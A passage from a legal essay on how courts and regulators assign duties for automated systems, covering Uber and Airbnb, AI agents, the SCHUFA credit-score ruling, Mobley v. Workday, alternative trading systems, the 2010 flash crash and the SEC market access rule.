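| Payment | Collected the fare and passed on part of it | Collected the rent and passed it on |
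| Quality | Had some control over cars, drivers and their conduct, and could exclude drivers | Let hosts and guests review each other |

Both companies handled the money, so this cannot have decided either case. Price, selection and whether a market already existed seem to have mattered most. Whether a market already existed is a strange measure of control, because a platform may create a market and leave everyone in it free to set their own terms, or enter an old market and come to dominate it. But it helps explain why the judges saw Uber as the organiser of the rides.

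Neither ruling settled what the company owed its customers. The Uber judgment left member states to regulate the service within the general rules of EU law. France lost the Airbnb case because it had not notified the European Commission of its licensing requirement (Court of Justice of the European Union, *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence*, 2019). A country that followed the procedure and had a good enough reason might still impose duties on an online intermediary.

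### Predictability and evasion

An operator can usually predict the result of a control test more easily than the result of a resemblance test, because it knows whether it sets prices and chooses suppliers. It still can't be certain, since the European judges never explained how much influence is "decisive" or which of Uber's practices would have been enough. Aereo had won in two lower courts before it lost under a resemblance test, so its reading of the law was at least reasonable.

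A resemblance test is harder to evade than a control test because the company has to change something its customers will notice. Under a control test, a company can give up its formal powers and keep the practical ones. Uber, for example, could have replaced its maximum fare with a recommended one and still discouraged drivers from charging more by sending fewer passengers to those who did.

Advocate General Szpunar (2017) anticipated this problem in his advisory opinion before the judgment in *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL*. He argued that financial incentives and passengers' ratings can manage drivers at least as effectively as an employer's orders. A court that takes this argument seriously has to find out how the platform's software ranks and rewards people, and the operator holds most of that evidence. For example, the optional price estimate in the Airbnb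 judgment looks harmless, but it would look much less so if hosts who ignored it dropped to the bottom of the search results.

An operator that really gives up control has not evaded the duty, which may then properly fall on the driver or the host. But if a faulty boiler injures a guest, the host may have neither insurance nor the money to pay compensation.

### Software that chooses its own steps

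Someone might ask an AI agent for a cheap refundable flight to Lisbon and leave it to pick the website, the airline and the fare. Scalia's rule depends on who made the choice, which is difficult to decide here because the traveller didn't choose the airline and the developer didn't know about the trip. A court that looks for a deliberate choice by a person may find none, and would then have to rely on some form of indirect liability.

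A resemblance test avoids this difficulty. The traveller has used something very like a travel agency, regardless of how the software reached its decision. The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent that both books flights and sells shares, so a court would have to compare each task separately. It would also have to consider whether the risks are alike, as Justice Gray did when he compared telegrams with parcels. For example, an agent that looks like a travel agency to one customer might repeat the same mistake for thousands of others within an hour.

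The control test fits AI agents reasonably well because it has never required control over each step. Uber met the test because it capped the fare, selected the drivers and could exclude them, even though it did not drive the cars. The operator of an AI agent does something similar when it limits the agent's spending, decides which sellers the agent may use and takes a commission on each sale. The agent's freedom to choose its own steps is therefore weak evidence that the operator lacks control.

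The operator of an AI agent is in a worse position than Airbnb, which could point to hosts who set their own rents and had their own legal duties. An AI agent has no legal duties, so its operator cannot treat it as an independent supplier. If the agent sets a price, the law has to attribute that price to the operator or the user. The user is the better candidate if they download a model, write its instructions and run it on their own computer. Many cases fall in between, such as an employer screening applicants with a vendor's software.

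The Munich Regional Court reasoned similarly about a chatbot in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, much as Aereo had relied on the subscriber's click. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output because it had selected the training data and designed and operated the models, while the users had typed only simple requests. The judgment was open to appeal, and because it concerned copyright, it does not establish what a chatbot's operator owes its own customers. It is also less certain that the reasoning applies when a user writes pages of detailed instructions and so contributes much more to the result.

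## Tests that ask how much the machine's output decides

When a bank rejects a loan application because of a credit score, it has often bought the score from another company. The scoring company doesn't set the interest rate or choose the bank's customers, so a court applying the control test would probably not treat it as the lender. But if the bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, the score in practice decides the application before a loan officer reads it.

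Decisional weight is how much a machine's output determines the final decision, even when a human formally makes it. An output has no weight if nobody looks at it, and complete weight if software rejects people without showing their files to anyone. Many commercial products fall in between, because the vendor supplies a score or a ranking that the customer's staff can ignore.

When a vendor's software scores people and a customer acts on the score, it can happen that neither is answerable for the decision. The vendor can say that it only gave advice, while the customer can say that it followed a respectable score and doesn't know how the vendor calculated it. A court can prevent this by imposing duties on the vendor when its output largely determines the outcome. The EU's highest court did so for credit scores in 2023, and a federal trial court in California is considering a related argument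 about hiring software.

### The SCHUFA score

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells other businesses how likely consumers are to pay what they owe. It assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as its other members have. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered SCHUFA's duties in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

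OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. The company gave her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the Court of Justice.

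The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA if the lender alone had made a decision.

On 7 December 2023 the judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score affected OQ significantly.

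The judges also pointed to a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation to OQ. The bank might have to explain it but could not, because lenders generally don't have the information. Two companies could therefore divide the scoring and lending between them to avoid giving an explanation that a single company doing both would owe.

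This reasoning is persuasive for the duty to explain, because only the scorer knows how it reached the score. It is somewhat less persuasive for the right to have a human intervene, which also follows from the ruling, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a score but can't grant the loan.

### What the scorer owes

Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

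A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide those rights too. The Court of Justice of the European Union added that such a law must require sound statistical methods, steps to reduce and correct errors, and measures to prevent discrimination. Whichever exception applies, the company must give people who ask "meaningful information about the logic involved" and faces tighter limits on using sensitive data.

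The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. A German statute allowed businesses to use credit scores under certain conditions. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR, partly because it regulated the use of a score but not its production. The Court of Justice left that question to them.

The ruling makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers behave, which is awkward because the scorer may not know what they do with its scores. The same score could be a decision when a bank follows it and only information when a landlord barely looks at it. The judges also didn't say how strong the reliance has to be. They didn't need to, given the finding about "almost all cases", but a scorer whose customers follow its scores 70% of the time can't tell from the judgment what its duties are, so its safest course is to treat every score as a decision.

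The judgment interprets Article 22 as it stood in December 2023, so a later amendment could change its effect. Widening the exceptions would permit more automated scoring without changing who makes the decision, but narrowing the definition of "decision" could reverse the ruling.

### One hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, an American supplier of human resources systems. He says every application failed. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

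Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out his allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). One night he applied for a customer service job at 12:55 and was rejected at 1:50. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a post whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Many employers also made him take a personality test, and he alleged that people with depression were likely to do worse on these tests.

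American employment discrimination laws bind employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Workday argued that it was a software vendor, so none of these terms covered it.

Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected this argument in January 2024 but let him try again. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), one weakness was that he had not said whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. On 12 July 2024 Lin rejected the argument for good. The statutes define an employment agency largely by whether it acts to "procure" employees for an employer, which Lin took to mean finding them. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday's software became involved only after he had chosen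 to apply.

The theory that Workday was the employers' agent succeeded. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated them.

Lin did not think it mattered that software did the work. Earlier courts had looked at the function the employer delegated, not at how the agent carried it out. In one of those cases, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that led to higher retirement payments for men. Under Workday's argument, Lin wrote, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

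Lin was also concerned about a gap in protection. At the hearing, she asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers what it does. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about this. It seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent. As in SCHUFA, a duty that bound only the final decision-maker would have given no protection once two companies shared the work.

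The order also limited which software providers count as an employer's agents. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the employer has made the decision, and the company that wrote the spreadsheet program is not its agent. Neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday's software allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

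Workday argued that it was up to Congress to fill any gap in the law. Judge Lin answered that Congress had already done so by including agents in the definition of an employer. This is a good answer under these statutes, but a judge could not give it under a statute that named only employers.

At this stage, Lin had to treat plausible allegations as true. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. The surviving claims allege "disparate impact", meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever its purpose.

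### The collective and the 1.1 billion applications

Under American age discrimination law, workers can sue together in a "collective", which each of them must choose to join. On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally approved one in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". The order's immediate effect was only to let the plaintiffs notify these people and invite them to join.

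Workday objected that nobody had been denied a recommendation, because it did not recommend anyone. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that someone scored "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software never rejected anyone by itself.

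Workday also said that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" in the period, and warned of hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. The 1.1 billion figure does not measure the size of the collective because it counts applications rather than people. Lin also noted that it did not account for the limits in the collective's definition, which excludes anyone the AI features did not assess. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined.

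At this stage, Lin largely set aside how much weight each employer gave to the software's results. Whether the software disadvantages older applicants was a question common to the whole collective, regardless of that weight. The plaintiffs' alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, and a biased score could cause that even at an employer that sometimes overrides the score.

This reasoning is sound if the plaintiffs want an order against using a biased tool. It is less helpful for damages, because an applicant whom the employer would have rejected anyway did not lose a job because of the software. Lin acknowledged that applicants' qualifications could affect their right to seek damages and expected a later phase of the case to deal with damages individually.

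### The rulings of 2026

Workday spent much of 2026 trying to narrow the case. Judge Lin ruled on one attempt on 6 March, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Lin dismissed the California law claims of people who lived outside the state because they had alleged no connection with it, but let them amend their complaint. Lin also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not explain how the software could have detected either condition.

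The amended claims were more successful. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe Lin's order of 22 June in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin allowed the California claims to proceed because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin rejected this argument and held, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. The disability claim, which now alleged that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, also survived. Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was liable for using the same tools to hire its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

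Lin then refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, finding that it would not bring the case closer to its end. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported the refusal on 6 July.

These rulings decided only which claims the plaintiffs may try to prove, not whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone or even whether Workday was an employer's agent.

### Workday's defence

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. The hearing on both motions is scheduled for 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments.

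Workday says it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

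This is a serious objection to suing as a group. If a vendor becomes an agent because of how much its software's output decides, and that varies between employers, Workday might be an agent of one customer and not of another. The plaintiffs have some evidence, since Workday's website advertised software that could reduce hiring time "by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". After advertising that its software does part of a recruiter's work, Workday can't easily claim that it leaves all of that work to the recruiter. But the advertisement doesn't show what happened to any particular application.

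Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features assessed the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. It notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday disclosed did not include it, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. These are real weaknesses in an age discrimination case, though some may reflect who holds the records. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Workday hosts the applicants' data and can see which customers have enabled AI features, although its contracts restrict its access to personal data without a court order.

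### Chang's reply

In *Algorithm as Agent*, the legal scholar Chang (2026) defends the agent theory against another objection, the common view that it depends on judges deferring to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the discrimination laws. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The EEOC then withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. Workday argued that earlier rulings on the age statute had depended on deference to the EEOC and were no longer good law. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive.

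Chang answers that the agent theory never relied on the EEOC. The statutes cover "any agent" of an employer without defining the term. In *Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that such terms carry their usual meaning in judge-made law unless the statute indicates otherwise. *Loper Bright* arguably strengthens that approach by telling judges to look for the best reading of the text. This seems right, and it leaves Workday with a weak argument on this point.

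Control is harder to establish. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts subject to the principal's control. An employer can't inspect the rules Workday's software uses to rank people, so it hardly seems to control those rules. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, switch off or reconfigure a feature, audit the results and override a recommendation. Chang calls the arrangement "Functional Control Inversion", because the principal keeps the formal power while the agent makes the choices.

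That may satisfy the legal definition, but it doesn't distinguish an agent from a tool, because a spreadsheet user can also cancel the subscription, change the settings and ignore the results. Lin even counted loose control in favour of liability, reasoning that holding Workday liable would be redundant if its customers supervised it closely. Distinguishing agents from tools therefore requires another test, and Chang uses decisional weight.

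### Where a tool becomes an agent

Chang considers a vendor an agent if its software rejects people before any human sees their files, and only a tool provider if it supplies a database of candidates without scoring or filtering them. Products that make recommendations for recruiters to review are harder to classify. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendations, but not if recruiters use them as one consideration among several.

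Chang gives two cases in which the vendor is not liable. The first is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won in May 2025. A journalist wrote the prompt and recognised within about ninety minutes that ChatGPT's answer was false. The journalist still decided what to believe. In the second, an employer downloads a freely available model and runs it without the publisher's involvement. The employer alone is liable because it has delegated nothing to the publisher.

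The downloaded model's output might settle every application, but even on Chang's account, that alone would not make a company an agent. The employer must also have handed the work to that company.

Software companies may object that liability on these terms would cripple their industry. Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced such liability for decades, and that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. The comparison is imperfect because a flaw in one vendor's software can affect thousands of employers at once. That increases the vendor's exposure, but it also makes the vendor best placed to correct the flaw.

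### California's definition and the Eightfold suit

California has written something close to the agent theory into its employment regulations. Since October 2025, the regulations have defined an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer". The definition expressly includes work done wholly or partly through an automated decision system.

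Chang describes Lin, the state's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers as three independent drafters, and considers their agreement strong evidence for the theory. They aren't very independent, since the lawyers were repeating a theory that had already won, and the regulators finished their text after Lin's order. But the regulation has its own legal force, so a vendor in California can no longer argue that agency is just one judge's idea.

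The words "in part" may also make the weight given to the machine's output less important there. A vendor whose score contributes to rejections could be exercising part of the employer's function even if recruiters often disagree with the score. Read literally, the definition might cover some vendors that Lin would have compared to a spreadsheet, so the courts will have to decide how small a part is enough.

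Another group of applicants has avoided the question of agency. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, they sued a company whose software recommends candidates to recruiters. The plaintiffs, whose lawyers include former EEOC chair Jenny Yang, brought claims under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law on investigative consumer reports. These laws regulate companies that compile reports on people for others to use, including in hiring, and they let people see and dispute the contents.

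Chang attributes the choice to Eightfold's lower decisional weight, since its software leaves the rejection to a human recruiter. That is plausible, though the lawyers may instead have preferred a claim that doesn't require proof of discrimination. If the credit-reporting laws apply, the applicants would get something like what OQ wanted from SCHUFA, without having to show how strongly recruiters relied on the score. But these would be rights to information and correction, which don't directly stop an accurate report from disadvantaging older applicants.

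### Measuring reliance

SCHUFA and Chang's test both require someone to establish how much the people who receive a score rely on it. How often they agree with the score can be misleading, although it is the obvious evidence of reliance.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company. A tool marks 800 for rejection, and recruiters review those files and reverse 2 of the recommendations. The recruiters followed the tool in 99.75% of the cases they reviewed, so they appear to be approving whatever it produces.

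A tool can have very different effects at two employers with the same agreement rate. If the employer is a hospital hiring nurses, and 798 of the 800 applicants have no nursing licence, the recruiters would have rejected the same people without the tool. At a call centre with no such requirement, the recruiters might have rejected only 560 of the 800 if they had not seen the tool's recommendation.

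| | Hospital | Call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for rejection by the tool | 800 | 800 |
| Rejected by recruiters who see the recommendation | 798 | 798 |
| Rejected by recruiters who don't see it | 798 | 560 |
| Rejections caused by the recommendation | 0 | 238 |

An employer's ordinary records lack the third row because recruiters normally see the tool's recommendation for every file. An experiment can supply that row. The call centre could divide the 800 files at random into two groups of 400, which would make the groups similar on average. Recruiters would see the tool's recommendations for only one group, but would otherwise review both groups in the same way.

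If the recruiters rejected 399 of the 400 files in the first group and 280 of the 400 in the second, the rejection rates would be 99.75% and 70%. The difference, 29.75 percentage points, estimates how much the recommendation changed their decisions. Across all 800 files, that would be 238 rejections. Because the groups may differ by chance, the estimate is uncertain, but the true effect probably lies between about 25 and 34 points. At the hospital, the two rates would be almost identical.

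A low agreement rate, by contrast, can understate the tool's influence. Recruiters who reverse 200 of its 800 recommendations to reject seem quite independent. But if they would have rejected only 300 people without the tool, it still caused 300 of their 600 rejections.

Recruiters in the experiment may read more carefully than usual if they know they are being studied, and they may be slower without a score to guide them, so they should work under their normal time limits. An employer would also be wary of treating live applicants differently at random. It could instead use files from vacancies it has already filled, provided that the recruiters don't remember the results.

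A tool that changes 238 decisions may be improving them, so a large effect is not evidence of discrimination. Testing for discrimination would require comparing the results for older and younger applicants, including those among the 200 whom the tool did not mark for rejection. If software rejects people without showing their files to a recruiter, the employer has delegated the decision completely, even if a human would have rejected the same people. That delegation is a good reason to impose a duty on the vendor, while the experiment would help determine who lost a job because of the tool.

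The Wiesbaden court found that banks refused almost everyone with a low score. This is evidence that the banks' decisions matched the scores, but it doesn't measure how much the scores affected those decisions. Banks may have refused some of those applicants anyway because of low incomes or large debts. This uncertainty matters less for the duty to explain, since people need to know how a company calculated their score before they can find out whether it was wrong.

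Workday's November filing contains a rough version of the comparison. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features did not cause the rejections. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply, so the comparison would need the rate at which similar applicants got interviews. The employers also chose whether to use the features, and those that did may have had more applicants per job or stricter requirements.

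A better test would compare similar applicants at the same employer with a feature on and off. Workday's customers can already turn Candidate Skills Match on and off, so some of them could probably run this test without new software. Applicants can't run it because they don't control the settings or the files.

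## Legal categories written for machines

The tests described so far determine whether a machine's work falls under an existing duty. Lawmakers can instead create a new legal category for that work, with its own duties. American securities law has added several such categories since computers took over share trading, so there is a long record of how they turn out. Britain has more recently done the same for self-driving cars.

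### The Delta options system

In the late 1980s three American firms built a computer system for trading options on government bonds. An option is a right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. Traders looked at offers on a terminal and telephoned a broker, RMJ, which entered their bids into the computer. A clearing house called Delta stood between each buyer and seller. It hid their identities from each other and guaranteed that both would honor the trade. A bank held the money and securities.

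The Chicago Board of Trade and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which sold competing products, argued that the Delta system was an unregistered exchange. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defined an exchange as a group that provides a marketplace or other means of "bringing together purchasers and sellers of securities", or that otherwise does what a stock exchange does "as that term is generally understood". The system did bring buyers and sellers together, but the Act also required brokers to own and run an exchange as its members. Three firms owned the system and ran it for profit, so to register it they would have had to hand it over to their customers.

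The SEC tried to avoid deciding whether the system was an exchange. In January 1989 its staff wrote that they would not recommend action against the system, and the Commission registered Delta as a clearing house without ruling on the question. Judge Easterbrook (1989), in *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, held that the SEC had to decide. He called the system "neither fish nor fowl" and expected automation to produce more like it. He thought the SEC could reasonably have decided either way, but it had considered versions of the proposal for five years without giving an answer. The court cancelled Delta's registration but delayed the cancellation so that the SEC could decide before investors had to close their positions.

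The SEC then decided that the system was not an exchange, and the Chicago markets sued again. Judge Posner (1991), writing for a two-to-one majority in *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. SEC*, upheld the decision. The system had no trading floor and no specialists, the dealers who use their own capital to steady an exchange's prices, but he conceded that it differed from an exchange "only in degree and detail". He gave more weight to the consequences of registration, which would have destroyed a promising competitor. He saw no gap in protection, since each of the three firms already faced comprehensive regulation.

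Judge Joel Flaum dissented. He thought the definition of an exchange clearly covered any organisation that brings buyers and sellers together, whatever else it lacks. He also suspected that there was a gap in regulation. The system's customers were large institutions that could look after themselves, but heavy trading in options can move the price of the underlying bonds, which other people own. An exchange must have rules that protect the public, and the system's customers had no obligation to keep the market orderly.

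Flaum had the better reading of the definition, but Posner was right about its consequences. The 1934 Act gave the judges only two choices, and neither suited a computer. Posner's real objection was to the requirement that members own the exchange, which did little to protect anyone trading options through a terminal. A court could not remove that requirement and keep the useful duties, such as watching for manipulation.

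### Regulation ATS

By 1998 private trading systems handled more than 20% of orders in Nasdaq-listed shares, and the SEC had found the kind of gap that Posner thought did not exist. Dealers had been using one private system, Instinet, to quote better prices to each other than to the public. The systems could turn customers away unfairly, might not be watched closely enough for fraud, and sometimes failed on busy days because nobody required them to have enough capacity.

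In 1996, Congress let the SEC exempt anyone from the 1934 Act and attach conditions. The SEC used this power in December 1998 in *Regulation of Exchanges and Alternative Trading Systems*. The regulation first widened the meaning of "exchange" to cover any system that brings together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and uses fixed, non-discretionary methods to match them. It then exempted most of the newly covered systems, provided they registered as brokers and accepted a shorter set of duties. It also let exchanges operate for profit, so a firm like those behind Delta could now choose to be regulated as an exchange or as a broker.

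| Status | Main duties under the 1998 rules |
|---|---|
| Registered exchange | Police its members, submit rule changes to the SEC, admit any qualified broker |
| Alternative trading system with less than 5% of trading | Register as a broker, report to the SEC, keep records, avoid the word "exchange" in its name |
| Alternative trading system with 5% or more of trading in a security | Also publish its best-priced orders through a registered market |
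| Alternative trading system with 20% or more of trading in a security | Also apply objective standards when admitting customers, and maintain enough capacity and backup plans |

A system that calls its customers' offers "indications of interest" and asks them to confirm each trade can still meet the definition, because the SEC treats such an offer as a firm order if the customer always or almost always confirms. Under this test, the confirmation button that kept Exlinea, the French car-auction site, outside the auction rules would not have helped if nearly every winning bidder pressed it. The definition does exclude systems that only send orders elsewhere, a distinction similar to the one SEC staff drew for crypto interfaces in 2026.

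Scaling duties by trading volume is a sensible way to fit them to the risk. A small system that turns away a customer does little harm, because the customer can trade elsewhere, but a system with a fifth of the trading in a share may be hard to avoid. The SEC could not have scaled duties this way by classifying every system as either an exchange or a broker.

The most important duty missing from the lighter status is surveillance. Unlike an exchange, an alternative trading system does not have to watch its own market for manipulation. The SEC intended to work with the industry's self-regulatory bodies so that they could do it instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Trading Systems* (1999) reported concerns about a resulting "regulatory gap", because exchanges had always been regulators as well as places to trade.

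### What a specialist owed

A specialist managed the trading in each stock on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Specialists held other people's orders, so they knew more than anyone else about who wanted to buy and sell, and they could also trade for themselves. In return, the exchange's rules imposed two obligations on them.

The "affirmative obligation" required specialists to support orderly trading with their own money. If sellers arrived at $40 and the next buyer offered only $38, the specialist was supposed to buy at prices in between so that the price fell gradually. Under the "negative obligation", as Flaum explained in his dissent from Posner's opinion, specialists could trade for themselves only when this was "reasonably necessary" to keep the market fair and orderly. If buyers and sellers could meet without help, the specialist had to stay out, even if the trade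 looked profitable.

Electronic trading took away most of what specialists got from this bargain. Until 2005, federal rules made other markets respect the NYSE's manual prices, and an order sent there could wait 10 to 20 seconds for an answer. The SEC then withdrew that protection from prices that were not immediately available, and exchanges built systems that responded in less than a thousandth of a second. Traders with fast computers often knew more than the specialist. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1% in 2005 to 25.1% in 2009.

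The exchange responded by proposing to replace specialists with "designated market makers". The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) explains that these market makers, unlike specialists, would not hold customers' orders. They could commit money in advance through an algorithm, and they would have to quote at the best national price. The SEC approved the plan in October 2008. Narrower limits on aggressive trading replaced the general ban on unnecessary trading for personal gain.

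It was fair to reduce the duties of people who had lost the matching privileges. But much of the specialists' work had moved to high-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms often made money by standing ready to buy and sell, as specialists had, but many had no obligation to continue when doing so became dangerous. The NYSE could rewrite the duties of its own members but had no authority over firms that traded elsewhere, and the SEC had not decided what duties those firms should have.

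### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Most shares and funds stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but some briefly traded for a penny.

Those trades could happen because some market makers were obliged to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times. When they wanted to withdraw, they met this obligation with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Automated orders to sell at any price reached these quotes once the real buyers had gone.

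The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published their final report that September. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Gregg Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the report, explained how they had reached their findings. In his account, the trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. At 2:32 one large investor began selling 75,000 contracts through an algorithm that had no limits on price or time. About 15,000 offers to buy remained at 2:40, and about four minutes later the number had fallen to roughly 1,000.

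Shares followed the futures down. In interviews that summer, many trading firms told SEC staff that they had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast. Their systems had reached preset risk limits, and they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, were down 23% at one point, and Berman found it striking that buyers across the whole market could not produce $25 million to buy them at that discount. A minute later the shares were down 36%. They then rose by more than 25% in five minutes.

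The investigators examined 17 high-frequency firms, which accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, about their usual proportion. Roughly half of their orders accepted prices that others had offered, so they took about as much liquidity from the market as they supplied. They became net sellers as prices fell, and their activity dropped considerably after 2:45. Berman concluded that the evidence supported neither the claim that these firms caused the crash nor the claim that they stabilise prices.

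Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that market makers' traditional obligations had "fallen by the wayside", according to InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*. She asked whether firms that act as market makers in normal times should also have to support the market in bad ones.

Her question was a good one, but the lost duties may not have caused the crash. The shortage of buyers started in the E-Mini, which traded on a Chicago futures exchange where the NYSE's specialist rules had never applied. And the NYSE had specialists in October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in a single day. Flaum quoted the official report on that crash, which called liquidity "something of an illusion".

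A duty to buy might still have helped individual shares. $25 million is a small sum for the large trading firms, and a specialist would have been expected to buy Procter & Gamble well before it had lost a quarter of its value. But a firm that doubted its own data might have ignored the duty and paid a fine later. It also could not know which trades the exchanges would later cancel, which turned out to be those at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. The size of any benefit is therefore unknown.

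The evidence about stub quotes is clearer, because market makers had a duty to quote prices and met it with useless quotes. Such a duty needs a limit on how far the quoted price may be from the market. The SEC banned stub quotes later that year, as InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010) reported.

Regulators also relied more on automatic pauses. On the day of the crash, the Chicago exchange's software had stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price rose afterwards. By that summer, exchanges were pausing any large company's shares that moved by 10% in five minutes. A pause does part of the specialist's old job by giving buyers time to return, without requiring anyone to risk money. The duty falls on the exchange, which can carry it out with software and cannot leave the market when prices fall.

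### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Some fast traders were not members of an exchange, so they sent their orders under a broker's name. A few brokers let customers' computers connect directly to the exchange without checking the orders first. Schapiro compared this to lending a car to an unlicensed friend.

The SEC ended the practice with its market access rule of November 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have automated controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with a narrow exception for sharing some tasks with another registered broker. It therefore cannot rely on a customer's promise to check its own orders or leave the job to a software supplier.

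The SEC wrote this new duty for machines but gave it to brokers, which it already regulated. Brokers meet most of Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper. A trader can't reach the exchange without a broker, every broker has the same duty, and a computer can check an order much faster than a person can.

Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, was the first broker the SEC penalised under the rule. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, a technician installed new software on the servers that sent out Knight's orders, but missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when enough shares had been bought or sold.

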